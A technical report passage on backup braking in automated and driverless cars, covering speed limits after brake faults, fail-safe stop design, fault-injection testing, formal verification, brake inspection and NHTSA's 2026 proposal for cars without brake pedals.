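Waymo said it verified the actuators on test rigs and closed courses, but it published no failure rates, switchover times or figures for the deceleration available after a fault. It had also driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver, or about 3,000 hours at an average of 25 mph, which is far too little to reveal rare faults. The document therefore shows what Waymo designed for but gives little evidence of how well the backup worked.

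### How fast the car may still go

If the car is going to drive on, it should slow down enough to keep its stopping distance the same as before the fault. A healthy car that just meets the law stops from 100 km/h in 70 m. With only secondary braking, the stopping distance is 0.1v + 0.0158v², so the highest speed from which the car can stop in 70 m is

v = (−0.1 + √(0.1² + 4 × 0.0158 × 70)) / (2 × 0.0158) ≈ 63 km/h.

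The same calculation gives a limit for other faults:

| What is left | Deceleration | Highest speed for a 70 m stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four electromechanical brakes | 6.2 m/s² | 98 km/h |
| One diagonal pair | 4.5 m/s² | 85 km/h |
| Foot alone at 500 N in the illustrative car | 3.2 m/s² | 72 km/h |
| Legal secondary minimum | 2.44 m/s² | 63 km/h |
| Legal secondary minimum on a 10% descent | 1.46 m/s² | 50 km/h |

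Regulation 157 supports this reasoning for the cars it covers. An active system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, so a car with weaker brakes should drive more slowly. However, the regulation sets no speed limit for a car with a brake fault, and UNECE accepts that after a severe failure the system may no longer meet all the requirements.

The speed limit is not enough in traffic, because the car in front may still have full braking. At 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 26.7 m. If the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s², it stops in about 15 m. A car with only secondary braking needs about 63 m, so it must be about 48 m behind when the car ahead starts braking to avoid a collision. That is nearly twice the required gap.

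Slowing down also takes time, during which the car is still going too fast for the brakes it has. Getting from 100 to 63 km/h takes about 4 seconds and 95 m at 2.44 m/s², or about 10 seconds and 230 m at a gentler 1 m/s².

Driving more slowly reduces the harm if the last working brake channel also fails. At 63 km/h, a car has 40% of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h. But no speed limit makes it safe to drive for days on one channel, so the car should continue at reduced speed only until it reaches a suitable place to stop.

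### Stopping in the lane or driving on

Regulation 157 requires the system to choose the stopping place that most reduces risk in the circumstances. The options it lists are the hard shoulder, the roadside, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop. It normally waits 3 seconds before starting a lane change, but may start earlier if the fault requires it or the shoulder is about to end. Unless traffic rules are stricter, it should aim not to make a car approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

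A car that brakes as hard as possible can stop short of the best stopping place. With only secondary braking, a car at 100 km/h can stop in 168 m. Stopping at a lay-by 500 m ahead requires an average deceleration of only 0.8 m/s², so weak brakes alone don't prevent the car from using it.

Whether a car with a brake fault should drive on to a safer place or stop where it is depends on the traffic and the fault. Suppose the car is on a motorway with no shoulder, the next exit is 2 km away, and 1,000 vehicles an hour use its lane at 110 km/h. If it stops and waits 20 minutes for help, about 333 vehicles will come up behind it. If it drives to the exit at 60 km/h, the trip takes two minutes and only about 15 will catch up. If one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid a stopped or slow car, the chance of being hit from behind is 0.33% if the car stops and 0.015% if it drives on.

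Driving on adds the risk that the remaining brakes fail on the way. Even if every such failure caused a crash, driving on would be as dangerous as stopping only if the remaining brakes failed about once in 10 hours of driving. A healthy second channel fails far less often than that. A brake that is losing fluid or a battery that is running down may not be as reliable, and in that case the car should stop while it still can. It should also stop if it cannot identify what has failed.

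The numbers are invented, and the result could differ elsewhere. On a quiet street where traffic moves at 30 km/h, other drivers can easily avoid a stopped car, so there is little reason to drive on. In a dense motorway queue, the vehicles behind soon stop and shield the car. Stopping is most dangerous in fast, flowing traffic, particularly just beyond a bend or at night.

### Keeping the car still

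The fault remains dangerous after the car has stopped. On a 10% slope, a car whose brakes release would reach nearly 18 km/h after five seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance to the new driverless rules, the car should end fully stopped with the parking brake on.

The controller should apply the parking brake before it releases the service brake. It should then reduce the service brake pressure slowly and check that the wheels stay still, because the parking brake may not have worked even if its motors have run. If the wheels turn, the controller can reapply the service brake and call for help while it still has power to hold the pressure.

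Under Regulation 157, the system switches itself off at the end of the manoeuvre. The hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only if the car has been restarted and no fault affects the system's safe operation, so a restart is not enough when the car has a known brake fault.

### A stop prepared in advance

Every response described so far needs some working electronics. In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024), Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues propose a last resort for when all the electronics have failed. They first presented the work at a conference in 2020.

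While the car is working normally, a computer continually adjusts a hydraulic valve to the deceleration that would suit an emergency stop at that moment. A second valve holds back pressurised fluid stored in a vessel. If the electronics fail, a watchdog signal stops and the second valve opens. Fluid then flows through the preset valve to the brake master cylinder, and the car brakes at a constant rate until it stops. A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current angle, but a person aboard can still turn it.

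The computer chooses a new setting about every 0.25 seconds, between 1 and 9 m/s². It uses a map of the predicted risk at each point on the car's path at each moment over the next 10 seconds. Places where other vehicles will be score badly, and so do places where the car should never stop, such as a railway track. If the car is travelling at speed v, fails after a time t and then brakes at a, it stops after a distance of

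s = vt + v²/(2a).

The computer adds up the risk along each possible stop and chooses the setting with the lowest average.

The system has to take an average because it cannot predict when in the next quarter of a second the failure will occur. At 30 m/s, the car travels 7.5 m in that time. The valve also takes up to 0.08 seconds to move, so a failure can occur while the valve is between two settings.

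Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 40 m before a busy crossing. If it covers 3.75 m before the failure, it has 36.25 m left and must brake at 3.1 m/s² or more to stop short of the crossing. If another car is close behind, braking much harder would risk a rear-end collision, so the best setting is probably just above 3.1 m/s².

Testing every setting against every possible failure time takes a lot of computing for a device that should almost never operate. Duerr and colleagues instead store running totals of the risk along the path, so the computer can find the risk between two points by subtracting one total from another. The method made the same choices as the full calculation in about an eighth of the time, on processors including a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap hobby computer.

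The researchers tested the planning method on random risk maps and in simulated traffic, and they call for a more exhaustive evaluation. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had built the hydraulic part into a VW Golf, and an earlier paper examined how predictably a car moves during such a stop. None of this work shows how the complete system would perform in real traffic.

The main weakness is that the car stops without sensing its surroundings, so it cannot respond if a pedestrian steps out after the stop has begun. The fixed steering angle is also a problem on winding roads. A car braking from 100 km/h at 6 m/s² travels 64 m. If a bend with a radius of 500 m begins just ahead of it, the car ends up about 4 m off its path, outside its lane. From 50 km/h, it travels only 16 m and drifts less than 0.3 m. The idea therefore suits slow city vehicles much better than motorway cars.

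Crossings are also a problem for the planner. As the car approaches one, the planner selects harder and harder braking to stop short of it. Once the car can no longer stop in time, the planner switches to gentle braking so that the car clears the crossing before it stops. If the electronics fail while the valve is moving between the two settings, the car may stop on the crossing. Duerr and colleagues suggest solving this by planning several intervals ahead.

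The device's design also limits it in other ways. It presses fluid through the ordinary master cylinder, so it cannot help if the hydraulics have failed or if the car has only electromechanical brakes. A false signal from the watchdog could make a car with working brakes slow at up to 9 m/s², far above the 2 m/s² that the example requirement allowed for unrequested braking. As an idle backup, the device would also need regular tests of its pressure and valves.

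## Testing the backup brake

To test a backup brake, engineers have to make something fail on purpose, which they call fault injection. They then check whether the car detects the fault, switches to the backup and still stops. They usually start with a computer simulation, move to a rig with real controllers, and finish with a car on a track. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but they can test fewer faults.

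| Stage | What is real | Faults it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At most the software | Large numbers of faults and pairs, including total brake loss at speed | Anything absent from the model |
| Rig | Controllers and networks, sometimes pedals, brakes and batteries | Jams, short circuits and lost messages in the middle of a stop | Tyres, the road and the car's own wiring |
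| Track | The whole car | A few severe faults that the car should survive | Rare combinations, and faults too dangerous to try with people nearby |

### Thousands of faults in simulation

The engineers must decide which faults to introduce, in which signals and when. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) lists nine kinds of fault in a sensor or actuator signal, including a stuck value, a constant offset, a slow drift, a delay and lost messages. A brake with 20 signals can have 180 different single faults. Testing each one at 10 moments during a stop, from five speeds and on three road surfaces, takes 27,000 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is 225 hours in real time. Testing every pair of faults under the same conditions would take more than two years. Simulation is the only stage where testing a large share of the pairs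 is practical, because simulations can run in parallel on many computers.

*Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) proposes using mathematical analysis to reduce the number of runs. In its early experiments, two simulated cars had to reach the end of a 750 m road without colliding or exceeding 36 m/s. In one approach, software learns a simplified model of the simulation, which engineers can analyse instead.

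Simulation software can restrict the tests. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) describes using a fault-injection tool for Simulink, a common modelling program, on an electric bicycle. The tool could not activate several faults on the same signal, and applying one fault to several signals required changing the model. This makes brakes harder to test, because a loose earth bolt can disturb many signals at once. By default, a fault triggered by a condition also disappeared when the condition ended, so an engineer simulating a broken wire has to make sure the fault persists.

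For a simulation of electromechanical brakes (EMBs), Kwon (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Robust Control of Four-Wheel Independent Electro-Mechanical Brake Actuators*, described the faults with one equation:

T = εT_d + ΔT.

Here T_d is the braking torque the controller requests at a wheel and T is the torque the brake delivers. In a healthy brake, ε is 1 and ΔT is 0. If ε is 0.6, the brake delivers 60% of the request. If ε is 0 and ΔT is constant, the brake is stuck at one torque whatever the controller requests.

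At each step, the controller in this study corrects its previous command according to how the car's speed and rotation changed, without first working out which brake has failed. In simulations, the car stayed stable without help from the steering, even with severe faults that affected one side more than the other. A modified version of the controller also reduced sideways drift enough to keep the car in its lane.

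This method avoids the delay of diagnosing a fault, but if both brakes on one side are lost, the controller can no longer adjust speed and rotation independently. A diagonal split prevents a single power failure from disabling both brakes on one side. The method could also hide a fault from the driver, since the car still brakes in a straight line. A test should therefore check that the warning lamp comes on as well as checking the car's path.

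### Real controllers on a rig

A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects a real controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the car in real time. The controller receives the same signals as it would on the road, and its commands slow the simulated car. The 2026 framework injects faults into the signals between the controller and the simulator, so engineers do not have to modify the software in either one.

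Engineers record a fault-free "golden run", repeat it with a fault, and compare the two. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes this procedure on a rig with a real controller, a vehicle network, a steering wheel and pedals. A language model generates the fault cases, such as a speed sensor whose readings are wrong by a constant factor.

The comparison for a brake should give the added stopping distance. Suppose a car is braking from 100 km/h at 6.43 m/s² when a fault occurs after one second. The car has no braking for 0.3 seconds, and then the backup provides 4.5 m/s². The car stops in 60 m in the golden run and about 82 m in the faulty run. The 0.3-second gap adds about 6 m and the weaker backup adds the other 15 m, so faster detection would help less than a stronger backup.

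Rigs can also repeat the same test many times, which matters because a switchover may fail only when messages arrive in a rare order. Showing with 95% confidence that a switchover fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 25 hours at 30 seconds a run. To show with the same confidence that the car detects at least 99% of faults, it must detect all of about 300 different test faults, and these must be representative of faults that occur on the road.

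A rig can't test the parts it replaces. *Real-Time HIL Testing and Validation for Multi-ECU Smart Brake Systems* describes a rig for brakes with a controller at each wheel. It can test anti-lock braking, stability control and the coordination of regenerative braking during sensor failures, but a simulator replaces the main vehicle controller. In the 2026 framework, a prototyping computer replaces the brake controller. Such a rig can test the control logic, but it can't measure how long the production controller takes to restart after its voltage dips.

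Engineers must check that a wheel controller shuts down correctly and also measure how much braking the other three wheels can provide. *Safe State Definition and Verification for Distributed Multi-Controller EMB Architectures* (2026) notes that the EMB system as a whole has to keep providing limited functions when one controller shuts down.

*A Study on TSC (Technical Safety Concept) Design and Verification in EMB*, published in September 2026, describes tests of one EMB system in simulation, then on a rig and finally in a real car. At each stage, engineers disabled the main controller and interrupted network communication. The backup took over within the time allowed, with no noticeable effect on braking or on the driver.

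That is encouraging, but the study's abstract gives no detection times, added stopping distances or count of missed faults. The faults it lists are also among the easiest to detect. A slowly drifting sensor or a caliper that clamps too weakly would be a harder test.

### The whole car on a track

Track tests show how the tyres, suspension, wiring and driver affect backup braking. *Development of an Imperceptible Brake Failure Control Technology and Real Vehicle Application* reports that when a brake-by-wire car runs on its mechanical backup, both the hard pedal and the master cylinder's limited stroke restrict braking. The stroke needed depends partly on how much the hoses and calipers flex, which is easier to measure than to model.

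Engineers normally test a fault on the track only after the car has handled it safely on a rig. They can disconnect a booster at 100 km/h if the track is empty, but disabling both brake channels at that speed would be reckless. To reduce the risk further, they can start at low speed or give the test driver a separate way to restore the brakes.

Regulation 13-H requires testers to measure secondary braking by simulating the actual failure. They might open a hydraulic line or disconnect a power supply, then check that the car stops within the legal distance. Each test may include up to six stops, counting any the driver needs for practice. If the switch to the backup brake fails once in 100 attempts, six stops have a 94% chance of missing the problem. If the testers disable a circuit before the run starts, the car has already switched to the backup, so the test does not show what happens when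 the fault occurs during a stop.

UNECE requires two extra checks for regenerative braking, one with the electric part not working and one with it stuck at full force. The second matters most in a car whose motor drives only the rear wheels. In the illustrative car, the rear tyres can provide about 2.7 m/s² on a dry road before they start to lock, so a motor stuck braking at 2 m/s² would pass. On a wet road with half the grip, the limit falls to about 1.5 m/s², and the same fault could make the car spin. The regulation specifies good grip for these tests, so a manufacturer should repeat the second check on a slippery surface.

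Outside testers have more trouble choosing which electronic faults to test, because they can't see a memory cell or a line of code as they can a brake hose. UNECE therefore relies on the manufacturer's failure analysis, which must show how the system behaves after any one of the specified faults. If the car has a backup, the manufacturer must also explain how the car switches to it, how it is checked and how much braking it can provide.

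The approval authority may then test the failure of any individual unit by feeding in the signals that an internal fault would produce. The results have to match the manufacturer's summary of its analysis. A fault missing from the analysis has no predicted result to compare with, and probably nobody will try it. The full analysis also stays with the manufacturer, which only has to open it for inspection at the time of approval. A good testing body would read it then and choose some faults without telling the manufacturer in advance. (Cars without a pedal need other procedures, which GlobalAutoRegs lists in a separate proposal.)

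### What a formal proof covers

Even a large test programme tries only some of the possible sequences of events. In formal verification, engineers instead write a simplified model of the system and state rules it must always obey, such as "only one channel is in control". In model checking, a common form of formal verification, software checks every state the model can reach against these rules.

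*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* applied formal verification to the logic that switches a BMW automated driving system between its main and fallback channels. After a failure, the logic had to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. The model consisted of seven linked controllers with more than 6,000 possible combinations of states. The engineers checked 48 single faults and all 2,256 ordered pairs, since the result can depend on which fault comes first. Checking the pairs took seven days on an ordinary computer.

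The check found one case that the specification did not cover. If a communication network recovered from a fault at a particular moment, two operating modes could be active at once. A track test would be very unlikely to reproduce that timing.

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, found a similarly obscure error in their own design. The main controller could get stuck while trying to order a detour to a repair shop, because messages about a sensor fault had filled the network. The error appeared only when the model's network could hold three messages at a time, rather than one or two, and finding it took more than 10 days of computing. They fixed it by letting the controller read incoming messages while it waited to send its own. The final model had over a billion states and met all five safety requirements.

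These proofs are much stronger than testing where they apply, but they apply only to the model. Fu and colleagues assumed that:

- the system always detects a fault, and faults are permanent;
- the power supply and the secondary network never fail;
- changes of mode are instantaneous;
- faults occur only in combinations that leave some way to stop.

The BMW model assumed that all controllers update in step and that a corrupted message is always recognised and treated as missing. It also relied on other work to rule out failures with a shared cause.

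A proof that assumes there are no undetected faults or shared power supplies can show that the switching logic works correctly when its inputs are correct. It cannot show that the brakes are safe, because such faults and shared supplies are among the main ways a car can lose both brake channels. Engineers should use the rig to test these assumptions, for example by briefly interrupting the power, corrupting messages and measuring how often the car fails to detect a fault.

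### Faults that appear with age

All these tests normally use new parts. Over the next 15 years, a brake that passes them may still corrode or wear, and its battery may lose capacity, so the car has to keep testing itself and inspectors have to check it from time to time.

A start-up test can find a dead sensor, a broken wire or a valve that doesn't move. Gradual wear is harder to detect. If old grease and worn gears reduce the efficiency of an EMB from 70% to 50%, the motor torque that used to clamp the disc with 25,000 N produces about 17,900 N. A controller that estimates the force from the motor current alone will still calculate 25,000 N. The motor's position may reveal the lost force, but pad wear also changes the relationship between position and force.

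Inspectors can measure a car's braking by putting its wheels on a roller tester. *How to Inspect Brakes of Road Vehicles* (2025), from CITA, the international association of vehicle inspectors, calls the brake efficiency test one of the most important parts of a periodic inspection. UNECE requires that a car can produce its maximum braking force on such rollers, and that inspectors can check the electronics by watching the warning lamps after switching the car on.

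Owners seldom bring a fully loaded car to a roller test, and a lightly loaded car's tyres can slip before the test measures the braking force a full car needs. For example, if a car weighs 1,500 kg at the inspection and the grip coefficient is 0.7, its tyres slip on the rollers at about 10,300 N, but the same car loaded to 2,000 kg needs about 12,900 N to decelerate at 6.43 m/s². *Comparative Validation of the fBrake Method with the Conventional Brake Efficiency Test* therefore recommends estimating a loaded car's braking from measurements on a lightly loaded one.

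Such estimates are more useful if the inspector can see how much braking the controller requested. For example, a wheel might be expected to produce 3,000 N at 50% demand. If the rollers measure 2,150 N at that demand, the wheel brake is weak. If the demand is only 36%, the brake is producing the requested force, and the problem lies elsewhere.

The 2026 UN provision for reading these demand values live began with a CITA proposal for heavy vehicles, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Periodical technical inspection test of heavy-duty vehicle brake systems*. Manufacturers would declare reference braking forces for each axle, and inspectors would compare them with the roller measurements. Access would be read-only to avoid a cybersecurity risk. The manufacturers' association OICA objected that a standard connection would mainly benefit some toolmakers in a few countries, and that some countries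 did not use reference values.

By September 2025, CITA, OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA had agreed on a joint text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13 and 13-H* (2025). Under this text, inspectors would read the values with an external device through the vehicle's electronic interface, and there would be a 24-month transition period. The European Union is considering related changes. A 2026 negotiating text from the Council of the European Union covers both roller tests with reference values and electronic checks that actuators respond correctly and on time.

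Live readings will help inspectors find weak wheel brakes, but they do not test the backup, because both power supplies and the main controller are working during a normal roller test. A backup controller that cannot take over, or a link switch that is stuck closed, could go unnoticed. To find these faults, the inspector would need a service mode that disables one channel at a time while the car is on the rollers. Manufacturers could build this in, with a safeguard against activating it on the road.

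### Evidence to ask for

Someone assessing a backup brake should ask the manufacturer for:

- the complete list of faults considered, including pairs and shared causes, with reasons for any left untested;
- the worst detection time, switchover time and added stopping distance for each fault tested;
- the number of runs, every failed run, and the hardware and software versions used;
- a description of which parts of the rig were real and which were simulated;
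- track results for faults that begin during a stop, including on slippery roads, with hot brakes and with a weak battery;
- the assumptions behind any formal proof, with test results to support each one;
- results from aged parts, and proof that the self-tests detect a backup that engineers have deliberately disabled.

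## Approving cars that have no brake pedal

A driverless car could pass every test in the previous section and still be illegal because it has no brake pedal. FMVSS 135, the US standard for light-vehicle brakes, requires a foot control for the service brake and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The UN rules define secondary braking by what a driver can achieve with the pedal. General Motors stopped work on its driverless Origin in 2024, and TTNews attributes the decision partly to regulatory uncertainty about its missing controls.

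NHTSA proposed to amend the American standard on 26 June 2026 (91 FR 38593). The U.S. Department of Transportation says the aim is to distinguish how the rules apply to vehicles with and without manual driving controls. After a law firm asked for more time, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August. NHTSA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the existing standard still applies.

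### What the proposal would change

Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), both from law firms, describe the proposal in detail. Most of the changes apply only to cars that have an automated driving system (ADS) and no manual driving controls.

| Subject | Current standard | Proposal for cars without manual controls |
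|---|---|---|
| Service brake | Foot pedal | Commands from on-board systems |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | Commands from on-board systems |
| Brake input during tests | Limits on pedal force | The manufacturer's own specification |
| Start of the stopping distance | Force on the pedal | Transmission of the electronic command |
| Brake warning lamp | In the driver's view | In view from every seat |
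| Lamp for an applied parking brake | Required | Not required |
| Type of parking brake | Friction | Any type that holds mechanically (a change for all cars) |

The limits on stopping distance stay the same. A car with both an ADS and manual controls would also have to meet all existing requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car would therefore keep its working pedal.

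In a car without a brake pedal, "service brake control" would mean the part that turns the ADS's electronic command into braking. One example is a linear actuator, a motor that pushes a rod in a straight line, much as a foot would.

The braking command has to come from on board because a car that relied on a radio signal could lose its brakes if it lost the signal. AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, quotes NHTSA as excluding a system "in which the braking signal can only be sent from outside the vehicle". That wording seems to allow a remote stop command as an extra, though a designer shouldn't count it as a backup brake.

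### Measuring a stop without a foot

Under the current standard, the stopping distance starts when force reaches the pedal. NHTSA considers this equivalent to the moment when the ADS transmits its braking command. Both definitions exclude reaction time, as the UN test does.

Where the measurement starts matters, because a command may pass through several controllers before it reaches the brakes. If the command takes 0.1 seconds to get from the ADS computer to the actuator, a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m before it arrives. Measuring from the last controller instead of the first would leave out this distance.

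The new definition also leaves out failures that delay the braking command. If the main computer fails just as it should brake, and a second computer needs 0.3 seconds to detect the failure and send the command, the car travels another 8 m. The measured stopping distance doesn't change, because it is measured from when the command is sent. Anyone assessing the backup should also ask for the distance from the moment of the fault.

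Test engineers also have to decide what replaces a hard push on the pedal. In Automotive Testing Technology International, the compliance specialist Ganesh Shete points out that an ADS might request a deceleration, a torque or a master-cylinder actuator position. The industry has not agreed which signal matches a driver's panic stop. NHTSA would let the manufacturer specify this, so the manufacturer would have to define a maximum input and show that it represents an emergency stop. An independent laboratory would need the manufacturer's list of network signals before it could send the command.

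In *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, a study for NHTSA, Chaka, Stowe and colleagues (2025) explain that the limits on pedal force exist so that drivers of very different strength can stop any car. An ADS always has the same strength, and some designs may apply force directly at the friction surface, so a fixed range of inputs could be meaningless. They therefore suggest requiring whatever input is sufficient to meet the stopping distance. They also considered requiring the input that the ADS uses in normal operation, but a tester would struggle to confirm what is normal for a particular car.

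FMVSS 135 requires at least one of two consecutive hot stops from 100 km/h to take no more than 89 m. If heat reduces the friction, an ADS that requests a deceleration will automatically press the pads harder. Shete finds that the proposal doesn't settle whether this compensation may stay on during the test.

A car may pass or fail depending on whether the brake pressure is held constant or the controller can raise it. Suppose that 100 bar slows a car at 8 m/s² with cold brakes, and that heat reduces the friction by 45%. With the pressure held at 100 bar, the car slows at 4.4 m/s² and needs about 98 m to stop, including 10 m for the brakes to build up force. If the controller raises the pressure to 160 bar, the car slows at about 7 m/s² and stops in 65 m.

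It makes sense to leave the compensation on, since passengers will have it too, and to record the brake pressure. If the backup unit in this car can supply only 100 bar, a hot stop after a failure will take 98 m, which the 65 m result alone doesn't show.

### Failure tests and the command path

Several FMVSS 135 tests measure how well a car stops with a deliberate fault, such as a disabled anti-lock system or a failed hydraulic circuit. Chaka and colleagues identify two difficulties in applying these tests to a driverless car.

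Testers introduce most of these faults before the run starts. A human driver can ignore the warning lamp and set off anyway, so the standard checks that the car can still stop. An ADS may keep the car stationary or limit it to a low speed. The tester would then have to make the car operate in a state it would normally avoid. Not setting off is sensible, but it doesn't help if the fault occurs at 100 km/h, so it would be a poor reason to waive the test.

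A redundant brake may also hide the effect of a fault, because if the tester unplugs one anti-lock unit and a second takes over, the car keeps its anti-lock braking. The tester would have to disable both units to see how the car stops without it, and Chaka and colleagues note that testing with more than one failure could be a stricter requirement than other cars face. Disabling only one unit is more useful for judging a backup, because that test measures how well the backup stops the car. The tester has to disable the main unit, since unplugging an idle backup would change nothing.

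Such tests are feasible. In the next volume of the series, Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues (2025) describe brake tests by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and three industry partners. The first partner compared normal stops with stops after a fault in the primary brake and with the engine off, using both programmed and human control. The second cut the power to the primary brake unit.

Neither Sidley nor Crowell lists a new failure test or a requirement for redundancy in the ADS's commands among the changes. Sidley does say that NHTSA would delete test provisions that predate anti-lock brakes. Redundancy had come up earlier in Chaka and colleagues' work on FMVSS 121, the standard for air brakes on heavy vehicles, when one reviewer suggested that driverless trucks might need redundant braking control. The researchers replied that the standard didn't require this of existing trucks,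 so adding it would go beyond adapting the rules to a new kind of vehicle.

The same reasoning would apply to FMVSS 135, but it does not account for the driver's role as a backup for the electronics. A driverless car might have two brake units and two batteries but only one computer able to command them. According to the law firms' accounts, nothing in the proposal would prevent this. If the computer failed, the two working brake units would receive no commands, and they would not stop the car unless they were programmed to do so when messages stopped.

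NHTSA's amended standard would ensure that a car can physically stop when commanded, while separate rules would cover how it behaves in traffic. The agency began work on those rules on 10 March 2026. Until they exist, it can investigate unsafe behaviour as a defect and oversee recalls, but this usually happens after the cars are on the road.

### A parking brake that no longer has to slow the car

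FMVSS 135 currently requires a friction-type parking brake, which presses one surface against another. The requirement is older than the standard, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995) introduced to replace FMVSS 105 for passenger cars. According to Sidley, the requirement comes from a time when the parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake.

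NHTSA now considers the requirement unnecessarily restrictive and would drop it for all cars. A mechanical lock in the drivetrain could then serve as the parking brake. It would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill. It would also have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so a brake that needs electricity to keep holding would remain illegal.

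The two kinds of parking brake can hold a car equally well on the slope, but they act very differently on a moving car. Schrade calculates that a friction brake just strong enough for the slope could also stop a car from 100 km/h in roughly 200 m. A drivetrain lock typically drops a metal pawl between the teeth of a toothed wheel, so it can't slow the car gradually. If the pawl engaged at speed, it could skip over the teeth, break, or lock the driven wheels.

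Removing the requirement does little harm in a car with two independent service brakes. But some designs in earlier sections use the parking brake to make up for a lost pair of wheel brakes, or to finish a stop that regenerative braking has started, so they need a friction brake whether or not American law requires one. UNECE rules remain stricter because their parking-brake test includes slowing a moving car.

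### Warnings for people who cannot brake

NHTSA would require the brake warning lamp to be visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether and how to use the car. It also asked for comments on alternatives such as a message in an app. It would drop the requirement for a lamp that shows when the parking brake is applied, because the ADS monitors that brake.

A warning lamp is useful to passengers before the trip, when they can choose not to get in. At 100 km/h they can do little in response, and in an empty car nobody sees the lamp. Chaka and colleagues therefore considered sending the warning to the ADS as well as the passengers, or to the ADS and a service log that technicians could read. Some of their reviewers wanted all warnings to reach every occupant, while others wanted only the ADS to receive them.

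The warning to the ADS matters most for safety, because the ADS has to slow or stop the car. It is also harder to check, because a tester can see whether a lamp lights up but needs access to the car's data to confirm that the ADS received the message and that the message ended after the repair.

### Whether passengers should have a pedal

NHTSA argues that a brake pedal can be a hazard in a self-driving car because a passenger might press it, accidentally or deliberately, and override or interfere with the automated driving system.

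AAMVA wants NHTSA to keep manual brake controls for emergencies. AAMVA's members include the officials who register vehicles and the police who deal with them on the road. The association argues that first responders have long relied on human-operated controls to handle vehicles safely, and that these controls matter most when a vehicle has stopped working.

For the part of the dispute that concerns brake failure, a rough calculation suggests that passengers would press a pedal by accident far more often than the brakes would fail completely. Imagine a fleet that makes a million 20-minute trips a week, or about 333,000 hours of driving. If its cars lose all braking once in 100 million hours, the ASIL D target, the fleet has one such failure about every 300 weeks. If passengers accidentally press a pedal on one trip in 100,000, there are ten accidental presses a week, or about 3,000 for every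 complete brake failure. In such a failure, the pedal would help only if someone was sitting in front of it and reacted in time. The figures are invented, but the accidental rate would have to be thousands of times lower for complete brake failures to be more common.

The pedal would also have to work when the ADS's brakes failed, so a pedal that only signals the same electromechanical brakes would not help.

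First responders may need to stop a car that is driving towards them, or move one that has stopped on a railway line. They can't reach a brake pedal inside a moving car, and a pedal doesn't help them move a car that has lost power, because the parking brake is designed to stay locked without it. Responders would need a way to release the parking brake from outside, and instructions for doing so.

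Passengers may still have good reasons to stop a car whose brakes work, for example if they smell smoke. NHTSA wrote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct a car to stop, or how the ADS should respond. It intends to rely on its powers over defects for now and on performance standards later. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, had recommended in a 2020 best practice that passengers have some way to intervene in what they see as an emergency. It acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected results in moving traffic.

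AAMVA asks NHTSA to specify how passengers' stop controls and the on-board brake systems will work together before letting manufacturers remove the manual controls. This request is better justified than AAMVA's defence of the pedal. A button could offer much of what passengers need with less risk than a pedal, because the ADS can choose a moderate deceleration and a suitable place to stop. But a button that only sends a request to the ADS is useless if the ADS has frozen. A designer could avoid this by also connecting the button to the backup brake controller, which would stop the car if the ADS didn't acknowledge the request within a second or so.

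AAMVA agrees with NHTSA that remote commands should not be the only way to brake. It adds that anyone who operates a car remotely must hold an appropriate driving credential.

The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of American transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It objects to adjusting old standards to "accommodate" automated vehicles, and wants enforceable federal standards for these vehicles before companies deploy them. As evidence, it cites a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA told developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

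These incidents are mainly evidence about an ADS's decisions, since a car with perfect brakes will still drive past a fire engine if its software fails to recognise the scene. They don't show that the proposed brake tests are inadequate, but they support the unions' complaint that NHTSA would remove the driver's controls before it has standards for the system that replaces the driver. On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew a planned voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, which it expected few companies to join.

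In comments on an earlier docket about outdated vehicle rules, the suppliers' association MEMA asked NHTSA for a more limited change, which would keep FMVSS 135 as the baseline braking standard but revise its test procedures.

### Exemptions until the rule changes

Until a final rule takes effect, a manufacturer that wants to use cars without pedals on American roads needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds.

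| | General exemption (Part 555) | Special exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sale or other commercial use | Research, demonstrations and similar uses |
| Procedure | Public notice, comments and a published decision | Application and a decision by letter |
| Main condition | One of four legal grounds, and consistency with the public interest | One of seven permitted purposes |

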